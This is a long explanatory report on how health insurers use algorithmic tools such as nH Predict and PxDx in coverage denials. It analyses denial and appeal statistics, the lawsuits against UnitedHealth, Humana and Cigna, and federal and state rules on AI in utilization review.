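| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | about 360 |

UnitedHealth's refusal rate was three times Elevance's, but the two insurers refused about the same number of requests per member. UnitedHealth requires approval for fewer services, presumably the ones it is most likely to refuse. Original Medicare refused 22.9% of requests in 2024, but it received only about two requests per 100 people, so it refused fewer than one per 100 people.

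This matters for the industry's main reply to the inspector general. MedCity News' *OIG* (2026) quotes the president of Better Medicare Alliance, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, as saying that the June 2024 data were out of date because plans had since dropped more than 15% of their prior authorizations in the programme. Suppose a plan refuses 77 of 1,000 requests, then stops requiring authorization for 150 that it always approved. Its denial rate rises from 7.7% to 9.1%, although it still refuses 77 requests. If plans have mostly dropped easy approvals, newer data will show higher denial rates and fewer delays.

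Comparisons over time need similar care. The senators wrote that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for nursing facilities had risen from 12.6% in 2022 to 12.9% by June 2024. That compares a full year with a single month, and the increase of three refusals per 1,000 requests could easily be seasonal. If the inspector general and the Senate investigators counted in the same way, the insurer's refusal rates fell over the same period from 71.4% to 66% for rehabilitation hospitals and from 83.7% to 71% for long-term care hospitals.

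Marketplace plans are harder still to compare with Medicare Advantage. KFF found that insurers on HealthCare.gov refused 19% of in-network claims in 2024. These were bills for care already given, and insurers cited medical necessity in only 5% of refusals, administrative problems in 25% and "other" in 36%. When people appealed, insurers upheld 66% of the refusals. A patient can win an appeal over medical necessity by sending better records, but not an appeal over a service the policy excludes. Only about one refusal in 320 was appealed, so the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.8%.

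### The "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that many articles and social media posts attribute to nH Predict is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, as Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*. The figure comes from the complaint in the Lokken lawsuit, filed in November 2023, and spread again as news in September 2026. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

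If both allegations are true, people appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody contests the other 99,800, so the share of all refusals that are wrong could be anything from 0.2% to almost 100%.

The complaint's 0.2% figure is doubtful. It is far below the appeal rates for Medicare Advantage as a whole (11.5%) and for nursing-facility admissions (18%), and much closer to the marketplace rate of about 0.3%. It may come from another kind of insurance, or measure something other than appeals per denial.

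nH Predict projects how many days of care a patient will need, so its error is the difference between that projection and the days the patient actually needs. Even a correct count of wrong refusals would not give the tool's error rate. A forecast that is four days short does no direct harm if the coordinator ignores it. Wrong refusals can be attributed to the tool only after showing that its forecasts led to them, which the Lokken plaintiffs are trying to prove.

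naviHealth's 97% overturn rate in the inspector general's report may look like confirmation. But it leaves out the refusals that nobody appealed, and it concerns admissions to nursing facilities, whereas the lawsuit is about stays that ended too soon.

### Admissions without the algorithm

LeadingAge read the 97% as evidence that contractors' "algorithm or AI tools get the decision wrong". The inspector general's summary identifies the company that handled the requests but doesn't specify what software anyone used. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization in May 2023, thirteen months before the requests in these reports. If that is true, nH Predict influenced none of the refusals the inspector general counted.

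As in the Senate report, refusals were most common for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. If that is true, high refusal rates can occur without the program. Strict criteria and strict reviewers could also explain the three-point difference between naviHealth and insurers' own staff on nursing facilities. The difference could also reflect which insurers hire naviHealth, since those that want to spend less on nursing facilities have more reason to do so.

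The inspector general's figures also leave out requests to continue a stay. Nursing facilities submit two to four of these per patient, according to LeadingAge. In their letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare for much of the missing information: how many notices ending coverage it issued, how long patients had stayed by then, how many won their appeals, and how soon those patients received another notice.

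### Separating the tool from the policy

Three kinds of evidence would help most to settle the question. The most basic is a record of every request, with the service, the contractor, the decision and any appeal. The inspector general recommended that CMS collect such data regularly, and CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. CMS is testing a more detailed collection this year and expects to require it from 2027, but KFF thinks the data won't be available for several years. A record used to judge a forecasting tool must also include the forecast and the date payment ended.

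With those records, researchers could compare insurers that hired naviHealth at different times. Suppose insurer A hires it in January, and A's average nursing-facility stay falls from 25 days to 19 over the year. Insurer B doesn't hire naviHealth until a year later, and its average falls from 26 days to 24 in the same months. B's two-day drop reflects changes that affected both insurers, so naviHealth probably accounts for about four of the six days in A's drop. If B's stays shorten by a similar amount after it hires naviHealth, the evidence for that effect is stronger.

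Those four days would still be the effect of the whole contract, including new coordinators, frequent reviews and staff targets. To measure the forecast's own effect, an insurer could keep all of that in place and hide the projected date from a randomly chosen half of its coordinators. If stays were two days shorter for patients whose coordinators saw the date, the forecast would account for two of the four days.

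The third kind of evidence is an independent review of uncontested refusals, which would show how many were wrong, whatever the cause of the error. If clinicians reviewed a random sample of 400 uncontested refusals from the nursing-facility group and found 120 of them (30%) wrong, the estimated error rate for all refusals in the group would be 42% (the 17% already reversed, plus 30% of the remaining 82%). The sampling error would be about four points either way, whereas without the review the possible range is 82 points wide. The clinicians should judge each case first on the papers the insurer had and then on the patient's full chart, to measure how much difference missing paperwork makes.

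No published study appears to have done any of this for nH Predict. The inspector general has started a third evaluation, which LeadingAge expects to include an in-depth review of sample case files. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* estimates that the series will be completed in fiscal 2028. UnitedHealth published its own audit in November 2026, but Pifer Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that it examined how the company writes its medical policies, not how reviewers apply them.

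### What happened to the patients

Researchers have studied patients' health more, but mostly by comparing types of insurance rather than comparing people an insurer refused with similar people it approved. AcademyHealth (2026), a health research organization, concludes that prior authorization reliably reduces use of the services it targets, but the evidence on patients' outcomes is much thinner. *Adverse effects of health plan prior authorization on clinical effectiveness* (2025), a review of 25 studies, linked prior authorization to delays in care. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) adds that the same review found associations with preventable hospital admissions and shorter disease-free survival among cancer patients. The reviewers searched only for harms, so their work can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefit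 of avoiding unnecessary treatment.

Delay is the best-documented harm. KFF reports that an initial refusal postponed post-acute care by five to six days on average, which patients normally spend in the hospital. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimated that hospital stays before a transfer to a nursing facility were 19.6% longer in Medicare Advantage than for comparable patients in Original Medicare. The difference was 4.9% for patients who went home to look after themselves and so needed no approval for a facility. Waiting for approval is a likely reason for much of the gap.

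Shorter nursing-facility stays, however, may do little harm on average. In *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*, Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) used records of millions of hospital patients from 2015 and 2021, when Medicare Advantage was growing fast. They compared changes in outcomes between people who had probably joined because more plans became available and similar people in Original Medicare. Nursing-facility stays shortened from 39.6 to 21.5 days in the Medicare Advantage group and from 35.5 to 26.2 days in the Original Medicare group. After adjustment, Medicare Advantage was associated with 6.3 fewer days.

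Medicare Advantage patients did no worse with fewer days in nursing facilities. Their death rate over 100 days was 0.3 percentage points lower, fewer of them returned to hospital, and slightly more regained the ability to do tasks such as dressing and washing. This is good evidence that many nursing-facility days were unnecessary, as insurers say. It is less conclusive about refusals, because the researchers had no details of individual plans and could not tell which ones used naviHealth. They also excluded patients who had recently had an earlier stay in a hospital or nursing facility. The matching was imperfect too: 34% of the Medicare Advantage group was Black in 2015 and 13% in 2021, a change that the researchers had to adjust for statistically. Finally, an average over a million people may not reveal serious harm to the few whose payment stopped much too early.

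Patients' own reports are less favourable to Medicare Advantage. In *Postacute Care Services Use and Outcomes Among Traditional Medicare and Medicare Advantage*, Achola, Stevenson and Keohane (2023) studied 2,357 people who had used post-acute care. Fewer of those in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare said their functioning had improved. Roy and colleagues relied on assessments recorded during care, which may miss problems that begin at home.

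Roy's study did not cover rehabilitation hospitals, where insurers refuse over half of requests. Home Health Line, a trade publication, describes an April 2026 study of more than 270,000 people with a stroke or a hip fracture. Those in Medicare Advantage entered rehabilitation hospitals less often. Among stroke patients sent home with home health care, those in Medicare Advantage had a 30-day death rate that was 7.1% higher in relative terms, an increase that would turn a rate of 5% into about 5.4%. Refusals may have contributed, but if Medicare Advantage sends home some stroke patients who would otherwise have gone to a rehabilitation hospital, its home-care group was probably sicker to begin with.

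## How can a denial be challenged in court?

Insurers hold most of the records that could show whether a tool caused a refusal, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways for patients to get them. Courts have let at least part of three suits against large insurers proceed after a first attempt to dismiss them. In Lokken v. UnitedHealth and Barrows v. Humana, members of Medicare Advantage plans challenge nH Predict, the program that forecasts nursing-home stays. In Kisting-Leung v. Cigna, members of employers' health plans challenge PxDx, the process that matches billing codes against a list. No court has yet ruled on whether either tool made the coverage decisions.

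The law that applies depends on who pays. The Medicare Act governs Medicare Advantage plans, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' health plans. Public agencies must also obey the Constitution, which gives people who sue them a considerable advantage.

### Using up the appeals

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the first major ruling in the case, names eight other patients, or people acting for them, alongside the estate.

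A Medicare Advantage member normally can't take a denial straight to court. When an insurer ends payment for a nursing-home stay, the patient appeals to an outside contractor and, if she loses, asks the same contractor to reconsider. She can then appeal to an administrative law judge and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the nine plaintiffs had completed all four steps.

The Lokken plaintiffs argued that they were challenging the way UnitedHealth made its decisions, not the refusals themselves. Judge John Tunheim held that they still had to finish their appeals, because every claim began with a denial of care, but he waived the requirement. Courts consider three things before granting a waiver: whether the claim is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile. Tunheim found that the claims were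 not separate, but thought the other two reasons were enough. Appeals courts disagree about whether a claimant needs all three.

The harm was that a patient whose payment stops must pay for her own care or go without, and a later payment can't undo an injury that has got worse. The futility rested on the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that reached the late stages, which ended those appeals before a court could review its methods. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Tunheim did not find that UnitedHealth had done either of these things.

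Other courts may not grant the same waiver. In its *Defendant's Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025), Humana argued that Tunheim's waiver would be reversible error in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes Kentucky, where the Barrows plaintiffs had sued. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky avoided most of that dispute. Her *Memorandum Opinion & Order* held that three of the claims, including breach of contract, did not depend on the benefits decisions. The plaintiffs said they had paid premiums for an individual assessment but received one made by a computer. They could prove this without showing that any refusal was wrong, and they wanted to bring the contract claim for everyone who had bought the plan, including people who never asked for care.

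The Kentucky approach avoids the appeals but probably reduces what a patient can recover. If the claim is only about the price of the insurance, a woman who spent $40,000 on a nursing home might get back part of her premiums but none of what she spent on care. Patients who want the care paid for therefore have reason to appeal, whatever else they plan to do. Appeals are also much faster than lawsuits. No one has received any money from the Lokken case, which was filed three years ago.

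### Showing that the tool touched the case

Cigna refused to pay for an ultrasound for Suzanne Kisting-Leung, who became the first named plaintiff in a suit filed in July 2023. Twenty months later, a judge ruled that she could not challenge PxDx because Cigna had not used it on her claim.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the ruling in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). To have standing, meaning the right to bring a claim, a plaintiff must have suffered an injury traceable to the conduct she is challenging. Cigna submitted an affidavit from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers. She stated that when PxDx leads to a refusal, Cigna sends the patient a separate letter listing the service, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. She had found no such letter for Kisting-Leung or for two of the other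 five plaintiffs, Christina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow.

The plaintiffs had alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence of this. Judge Dale Drozd therefore accepted Kessel's account and held that the three women lacked standing to challenge the process. They did have standing to claim unpaid benefits, since a wrongful refusal to pay is an injury no matter how the insurer made the decision.

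InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reported that Drozd awarded Cigna "a partial summary judgment". This is almost certainly the same ruling, since the article names the same three women and affidavit. However, Cigna had filed a motion to dismiss, and Drozd used the summary judgment test, which covers evidence as well as allegations, only for the question of who had standing. He did not decide whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful.

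A letter that mentions PxDx can give a patient standing, but it can also count against a patient who waits to sue. One of Randall Rentsch's letters, from 2016, mentioned PxDx, and Cigna refused the claim at issue in February 2018. He says he learned what PxDx was only from ProPublica's article in March 2023. His plan allowed three years to sue for benefits, and California law allowed four years for his state claim. Drozd dismissed both claims as too late, partly because the letter had given Rentsch the chance to find out about PxDx. Rentsch's claim that Cigna had breached its duties under ERISA survived because the deadline for that claim depends on what a person actually knew.

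The Lokken plaintiffs are unlikely to lose on this point in the same way, because naviHealth's coordinators routinely run nH Predict for patients in nursing facilities. Their difficulty is showing that the forecast affected the denial. According to Tunheim's ruling, UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict", but in its 2026 brief the company describes the program as a planning aid that coordinators use and medical directors do not rely on.

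Patients should ask for their complete file as early as possible. The Barrows plaintiffs allege that Humana's employees refuse to give patients their nH Predict reports. But the lawyer Christine Huberty obtained one through a client's appeal, which is another reason to appeal before suing.

### Finding a claim that federal law leaves standing

State law gives people several ways to sue an insurer that treats them badly, but federal law overrides, or "preempts," many of them. Under the Medicare Act, federal standards for Medicare Advantage replace any state law on the same subject, except laws on licensing and solvency. Until 2003, the Act displaced only state laws that were inconsistent with the federal standards. Congress removed that limit, so a state law can now be preempted even if an insurer could obey both it and the federal standards.

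The Lokken plaintiffs made seven claims, and Tunheim dismissed five of them because federal Medicare law preempted them. Three relied on statutes in Minnesota, Oregon and California that require insurers to evaluate insurance claims reasonably, but federal rules already regulate how Medicare Advantage plans make coverage decisions. The bad-faith claim failed because the court would have had to decide whether UnitedHealth's refusals, and its use of nH Predict, were reasonable. The unjust enrichment claim would have required the court to decide what care UnitedHealth owed.

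The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care, without mentioning artificial intelligence. A court can decide these claims just by comparing what UnitedHealth did with what it had promised. Judge Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents.

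This is a narrow basis for such an important case. An insurer could weaken future claims like this by adding a sentence about software to its documents. And a plan whose doctors do make the decisions, but make them badly, has kept this promise. The outcome is also rather perverse, because the more closely federal rules regulate these decisions, the fewer state laws patients can use against an insurer that breaks those rules.

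ERISA also preempts many state laws, but it gives members of employers' plans federal claims, including one for benefits that the plan owes them. All six plaintiffs in Kisting-Leung lost this claim, at least for now, because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's medical coverage policy, which described her kind of scan as medically necessary for suspected disease in the pelvis. Drozd replied that the policy was a guideline for handling claims, not the plan itself. A claimant needs to obtain the plan document and quote from it.

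The other federal claim concerns fiduciary duty, the obligation of those who run a plan to follow its terms and act in its members' interests. The plaintiffs alleged that their plans required a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna's main defence was that its medical directors did make the decisions, because they signed off the refusals. Drozd rejected this, writing that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. His ruling assumed the plaintiffs' version of events, which they must still prove, and Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an algorithm at all.

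Drozd also let the plaintiffs use a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. He thought a doctor who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim could not even be overseeing the algorithm. ERISA would normally displace a state law about how insurers process claims, but it makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance. A law qualifies if it is aimed at insurers and substantially changes the bargain between them and their customers. Drozd found that the California statute met this test because Californians could no longer buy a cheaper policy that let someone other than a health professional make these decisions.

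State legislators can protect some members of employers' plans by requiring clinicians to make coverage decisions. These laws don't cover plans in which the employer pays the claims itself and hires an insurer only to administer them, and many large employers have such plans.

After these rulings, Rentsch, Samantha Dababneh and Abdulhussein Abbas could pursue the fiduciary claim, and Dababneh and Abbas could also pursue the California claim. If the three win the fiduciary claim, Drozd could order Cigna to change how it handles insurance claims. He has not decided whether they could also get money.

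### Getting the documents

In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked the court to divide discovery, the exchange of evidence, into two stages. In the first, the two sides would have examined only whether nH Predict had replaced medical directors in the named plaintiffs' cases. UnitedHealth could then have asked for judgment before handing over anything about other patients. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused because she thought the facts of the individual cases and of the proposed class were too closely connected.

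This probably mattered more than any later ruling on documents, because one patient's file can't show whether the company was following the forecast.

The two sides kept arguing over what UnitedHealth had to produce. Elkins resolved most of the dispute in a March 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Order*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
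|---|---|---|
| The program | Documents on its design goals, expected benefits and use, and the names of its developers | Its source code, and the data, rules and medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings | The value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Staff | Records of evaluation, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors, back to November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
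| Oversight | Its AI review board's documents on nH Predict, the members' names, and records of government investigations into AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Place of care | Policies and training for nursing facilities since January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals |

The staff records may be the most useful, because they could show whether managers punished coordinators whose patients stayed longer than the program projected. UnitedHealth had called the request overly broad and offered records only for medical directors, although the 1% target applied to the coordinators.

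UnitedHealth also wanted to withhold all material from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins ordered it to produce material going back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs could compare its practices before and after it began using the tool. She cited the Senate report's finding that the company's refusals of post-acute care had more than doubled. That total includes refusals of care at hospitals where, as she accepted in the same order, UnitedHealth does not use nH Predict.

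Withholding the source code does limited damage to the plaintiffs' case, because their contract claims depend on who made the decisions, and performance reviews and emails are better evidence of that. But the plaintiffs lose the chance to check nH Predict for faults, as an expert did with the program in the Arkansas trial when he recalculated a woman's hours by hand. If nH Predict has a similar fault, the documents that UnitedHealth must produce may not reveal it.

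Elkins did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. She called this a question about the merits that the parties could address later.

In the Cigna case, the company has given the patients' lawyers nearly 2.1 million pages, according to Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), a filing in which the plaintiffs and Cigna asked for more time. By late August, the patients' lawyers had questioned a company representative and seven other Cigna witnesses under oath. They share documents and witnesses with the lawyers in Snyder v. Cigna, a similar class action in Connecticut. The public has seen very little of this evidence, because it generally becomes public only when one side files it in court or presents it at trial.

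### Winning certification as a class

Few patients could afford this kind of lawsuit alone, especially over a $350 blood test like van Terheyden's. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but a judge must first certify the class. Among other things, the plaintiffs must show that their claims share a question whose answer would help resolve all of them.

Cigna has defeated class certification on this ground before. According to *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment* in Becker's Payer Issues, a judge refused to certify a class of people who said the company had inflated the price of medical devices. He agreed with Cigna that the case would require assessing each member's health plan individually, since the company's conduct might be allowed under some plans and forbidden under others.

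The PxDx plaintiffs could face the same objection. If 1,000 employers' plans all promised a decision "by a Medical Director", one ruling on whether PxDx breaks that promise would cover all of them. But if 400 of those plans promised only a decision by Cigna, the ruling would not help their members. A class could more easily challenge the process itself, because Cigna's doctors handled these refusals in batches, apparently without considering anything specific to the patient.

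In the UnitedHealth case, what the insurer promised is probably easier to prove than what happened to each patient, since an insurer writes similar documents for all its members. UnitedHealth can argue that its coordinators and medical directors made individual judgements. The patients' best answer would be evidence that applied to everyone, such as a target for length of stay or a training manual.

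The plaintiffs must also calculate what class members lost. One method is to pay patients for the care that UnitedHealth refused, but then someone may have to decide how many more days each patient needed. The other method, which the plaintiffs call a "price premium", treats members as having paid too much for their insurance because they paid for review by clinicians and did not get it. This method doesn't require anyone to read members' medical files. If the missing review was worth $5 a month, a member of two years lost $120.

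UnitedHealth's newest defence targets the second method. Under the filed-rate doctrine, people cannot use common-law claims to challenge a price that a government regulator has approved. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) explains how this might apply to Medicare Advantage. Each year CMS sets a benchmark for each county, which estimates the monthly cost of covering a person there. A plan then submits a bid based on its expected costs. If CMS accepts a bid of $1,040 against a benchmark of $1,000, the plan must collect the other $40 elsewhere, usually from members' premiums. If the bid is $900, the plan returns part of the difference to the government and spends the rest on extra benefits.

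If a court ruled that members should have paid $35 instead of $40, it would in effect replace a price CMS had approved. UnitedHealth says the doctrine forbids this. It also points out that many members pay no premium, which would make their overpayment hard to calculate even if the defence failed.

In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026), the patients reply that a regulator has not approved a practice it never knew about. They cite a 2023 decision in which Tunheim rejected the filed-rate defence because a car insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the agency. The success of UnitedHealth's defence may therefore depend largely on what it told CMS about nH Predict. The patients also objected that the defence came too late, since they had disclosed their price theory in July 2024. UnitedHealth answered that the patients did not explain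 that they meant to attack its bids until April 2026.

Elkins allowed the defence on September 1, 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). She issued no written order, and her decision means only that UnitedHealth may make the argument. If the argument succeeds, the patients could still seek payment for refused care, but they would lose the method that suits a class best. A claim about price avoids questions about each patient's treatment, and in Kentucky it also avoided the appeals, but the filed-rate doctrine can block this kind of claim.

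At the same hearing, Elkins gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to submit their expert evidence. An earlier schedule, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), shows that this evidence is for class certification. As of August, neither side had questioned a witness under oath. As of early December, the court appears not to have decided whether to certify a class, and it has not considered whether the filed-rate defence is valid.

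The Cigna case is further along. Under the dates both sides proposed in August, the patients' request to certify a class was due on October 29, 2026, Cigna's response is due on January 11, 2027, and the patients' reply is due on March 15. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. If the judge refuses to certify a class, Dababneh and Rentsch could continue on their own, but the sums at stake would hardly justify the cost of a trial.

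### Why suits against public agencies have stopped more tools

A person whose state cuts her home care can invoke the Constitution, which forbids states to take away someone's property without due process of law. The Supreme Court decided in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) that welfare benefits count as property for this purpose, so agencies owe recipients notice, reasons and a hearing, usually before the benefit stops. The Lokken plaintiffs lack this right because courts rarely apply the rule to private insurers. Someone suing state officials over a federal right also doesn't generally have to finish the state's own appeals first.

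Due process rights make the tool itself easier to challenge. In Idaho, a federal judge held that the state's budget software was so unreliable that using it violated due process, and the state agreed to replace it. A patient suing UnitedHealth under her contract must show that nH Predict made a decision the company had promised its staff would make. Showing that the tool forecasts badly is not enough.

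Agencies must also follow rule-making law, which requires them to publish a new rule and invite comments before it takes effect. In Arkansas, seven recipients persuaded a judge to bar the state from using its home-care formula for anyone because it had not given the public proper notice. They did not have to prove that the formula had given anyone too few hours. Insurers have no similar duty to announce a new program.

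The biggest difference between suing an agency and suing an insurer may be that agencies seldom dispute what their software does. Arkansas's nurses were not allowed to change the formula's result, and Michigan's system made fraud findings with no employee involved, so the courts could go directly to whether this was lawful. UnitedHealth and Cigna say that doctors make their decisions, so patients who sue them must first spend years establishing what happened. This makes an insurer whose software is officially advisory much harder to sue than an agency whose software officially decides, even if both affect people in the same way.

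The remedies also differ. States are generally immune from claims for money, so lawyers who sue them usually ask the judge to stop the practice, which a judge can do early in a case. Arkansas recipients got their first protection within about a month of suing. The suits against insurers ask for such orders too, but they also seek money through class actions, which move slowly.

Winning against an agency often achieves less than it seems to. Arkansas could have kept its formula once it had held hearings, and the Tennessee case still has no final order. Comparing these cases with the suits against insurers is also a little unfair, because the insurer suits are newer and there are only a few of them. A judgment against Cigna in 2027 would change the comparison. So far, the insurer suits have produced documents, sworn testimony and a clearer account of how the companies say their tools work,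 but no court has ordered an insurer to stop using one.

| Type of payer | Available claim | Main obstacle | Remedy obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage plan (Lokken, Barrows) | Breach of contract and of good faith, if the plan promised that people would decide | The appeals requirement, federal preemption, and proof that the tool decided | In Lokken, an order to produce internal records; no payment to patients |
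| Employer's health plan (Kisting-Leung) | Breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA, and some state insurance laws | Proof that the tool handled the claim, and plan terms that may differ across a class | Nearly 2.1 million pages and sworn testimony; no ruling on whether PxDx is lawful |
| State home-care programme (Arkansas, Idaho) | Due process and, in Arkansas, rule-making law | The state can adopt a formula again after proper notice, and is generally immune from claims for money | Arkansas: a temporary ban on the formula. Idaho: an agreement to replace the tool and protect budgets meanwhile |
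| State eligibility system (Tennessee) | Due process, the Medicaid Act and disability law | Slow progress from a ruling to a remedy | A ruling that the state broke the law; several faults fixed during the case |
| State unemployment agency (Michigan) | Due process | Years of argument over whether people could sue the state for money | An end to automatic fraud findings, refunds, and $20 million in compensation |

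## What should the rules require?

The patients suing UnitedHealth have to rely on a promise in the company's own plan documents. An insurer can rewrite those documents, but it can't change duties that legislators and regulators impose. Most current rules on software in coverage decisions require a person to take part in a refusal, but far fewer require anyone to check what that person did.

### What a Medicare Advantage refusal must rest on

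CMS issued its main rule in April 2023, and Medicare Advantage plans had to follow it from January 2024. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires plans deciding medical necessity to consider factors that include Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. A plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and it must publish them with the supporting evidence.

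In a February 2024 memo, CMS said that a plan may use an algorithm to assist with a decision but remains responsible for following the rule. AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* quotes the memo as ruling out an algorithm that decides coverage from "a larger data set instead of the individual patient's medical history". WHCA's *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule*, a summary for nursing homes, quotes a passage that would apply to tools like nH Predict. Software may predict a length of stay, but a plan can't end care on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care.

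Under this rule, a plan can't end coverage for the woman with the broken hip on day 17 just because the program projected 17 days. But the plan can still schedule her reassessment for that day and grade its coordinators on how closely total days match the projections. A medical director who then reads her notes and refuses more days has followed the rule.

### Deadlines, reasons and published figures

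A second CMS rule, issued in 2024, covers prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federal marketplace. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid plans have had seven days to decide a standard request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one. These time limits do not apply to marketplace plans, according to Becker's *Payers’ prior authorization denial rates go public*.

A deadline protects patients from long waits but doesn't make the answers more accurate. Most answers were already quick. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found a median response time of about one day for standard requests in 2025. Plans have to publish only the median and the mean, which can hide the slow cases. If a plan answers 900 requests in one day and 100 in three weeks, its median is one day and its mean is three days.

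Plans must also give a specific reason for each refusal. According to McDermott+'s *CMS Releases Advancing Interoperability and Improving Prior Authorization Processes Final Rule* (2024), the doctor should be able to tell from it why the plan refused and how to resubmit or appeal. Cigna's reason for refusing Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, "not medically necessary", would fail that standard. The rule would not have helped him, though, because it excludes employer plans and care already given. A specific reason can still be wrong, and the plan does not have to disclose whether software suggested it.

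Third, by March 31 each year, plans must publish their refusal rates, the share of refusals they reversed on appeal, and their response times for the previous year. KFF collected the first set of these figures from the largest insurers.

| Standard requests, 2025 | Medicare Advantage | Medicaid managed care | Federal marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 12% | 14% | 18% |
| Appealed refusals reversed | 67% | 47% | 43% |

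The 12% and the 7.7% that KFF reported for Medicare Advantage in 2024 measure different things. The 7.7% is the share of all requests that were refused. The 12% covers only standard requests to six large insurers, and KFF weighted it by their membership. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One gets one request per member and refuses 12% of them, and the other gets three per member and refuses 4%. The average weighted by membership is 8%, but the two insurers together refuse 6% of all requests.

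The figures insurers report don't show whether software is acting as a gatekeeper, because insurers combine all medical services into one rate, may leave out the number of requests, and don't separate the decisions that involved software. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or refused using technology such as AI. This would help, but a plan could still report that a doctor made every refusal.

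### How many insurers published

Estimates of compliance vary widely. For its *CMS-0057-F Compliance Scorecard* (2026), Artificer Health, which sells software in this field, ran an automated search for the published figures of 1,276 plans and state programmes. It gave 122 of them, or about 10%, a passing grade and found no evidence of publication for 1,106.

KFF searched for the largest insurers' reports and found most of them. The reports it found covered at least 95% of members for five of the six Medicare Advantage companies and 83% for the sixth, Elevance. It could not find marketplace figures for CVS, which had 5% of that market.

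The automated search probably missed many reports. It passed none of the 30 Medicaid plans it checked, whereas KFF found reports covering more than 35 million people in such plans. Artificer Health's *CMS-0057-F Scorecard* (2026) warns that plans may have published in places the search did not reach. Its list also includes at least one contract with the prefix Medicare uses for drug-only plans, which don't have to report. Still, a patient comparing plans is unlikely to search more thoroughly than a program built to find these reports. CMS seems to have recognized this, because in July 2026 it specified that a page does not count as public if people cannot reach it by ordinary navigation.

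Massachusetts got more from disclosure by requiring more detailed data. In 2025 it made insurers report the number of prior authorization requests for each type of service. After publishing an analysis, the state banned prior authorization for many in-network services. Some of these, such as physical therapy, had generated many requests, which insurers nearly always approved.

### Four designs in state law

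States have mostly added their AI rules to older laws on utilization review. Maryland and Nebraska bar insurers from denying, delaying or changing care based solely on an algorithm, according to *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* reports that Georgia will do the same from January 2027 and will also require a licensed clinician to approve each denial.

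Other states require a clinician to make the decision. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. Arizona requires medical directors to "individually review" refusals and exercise "independent medical judgment".

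Utah relies on disclosure, requiring insurers to tell the public, the regulator, doctors in their network and members that they use AI in utilization review. A general notice would not have told Suzanne Kisting-Leung whether Cigna had used PxDx on her claim, which she needed to know to sue over it.

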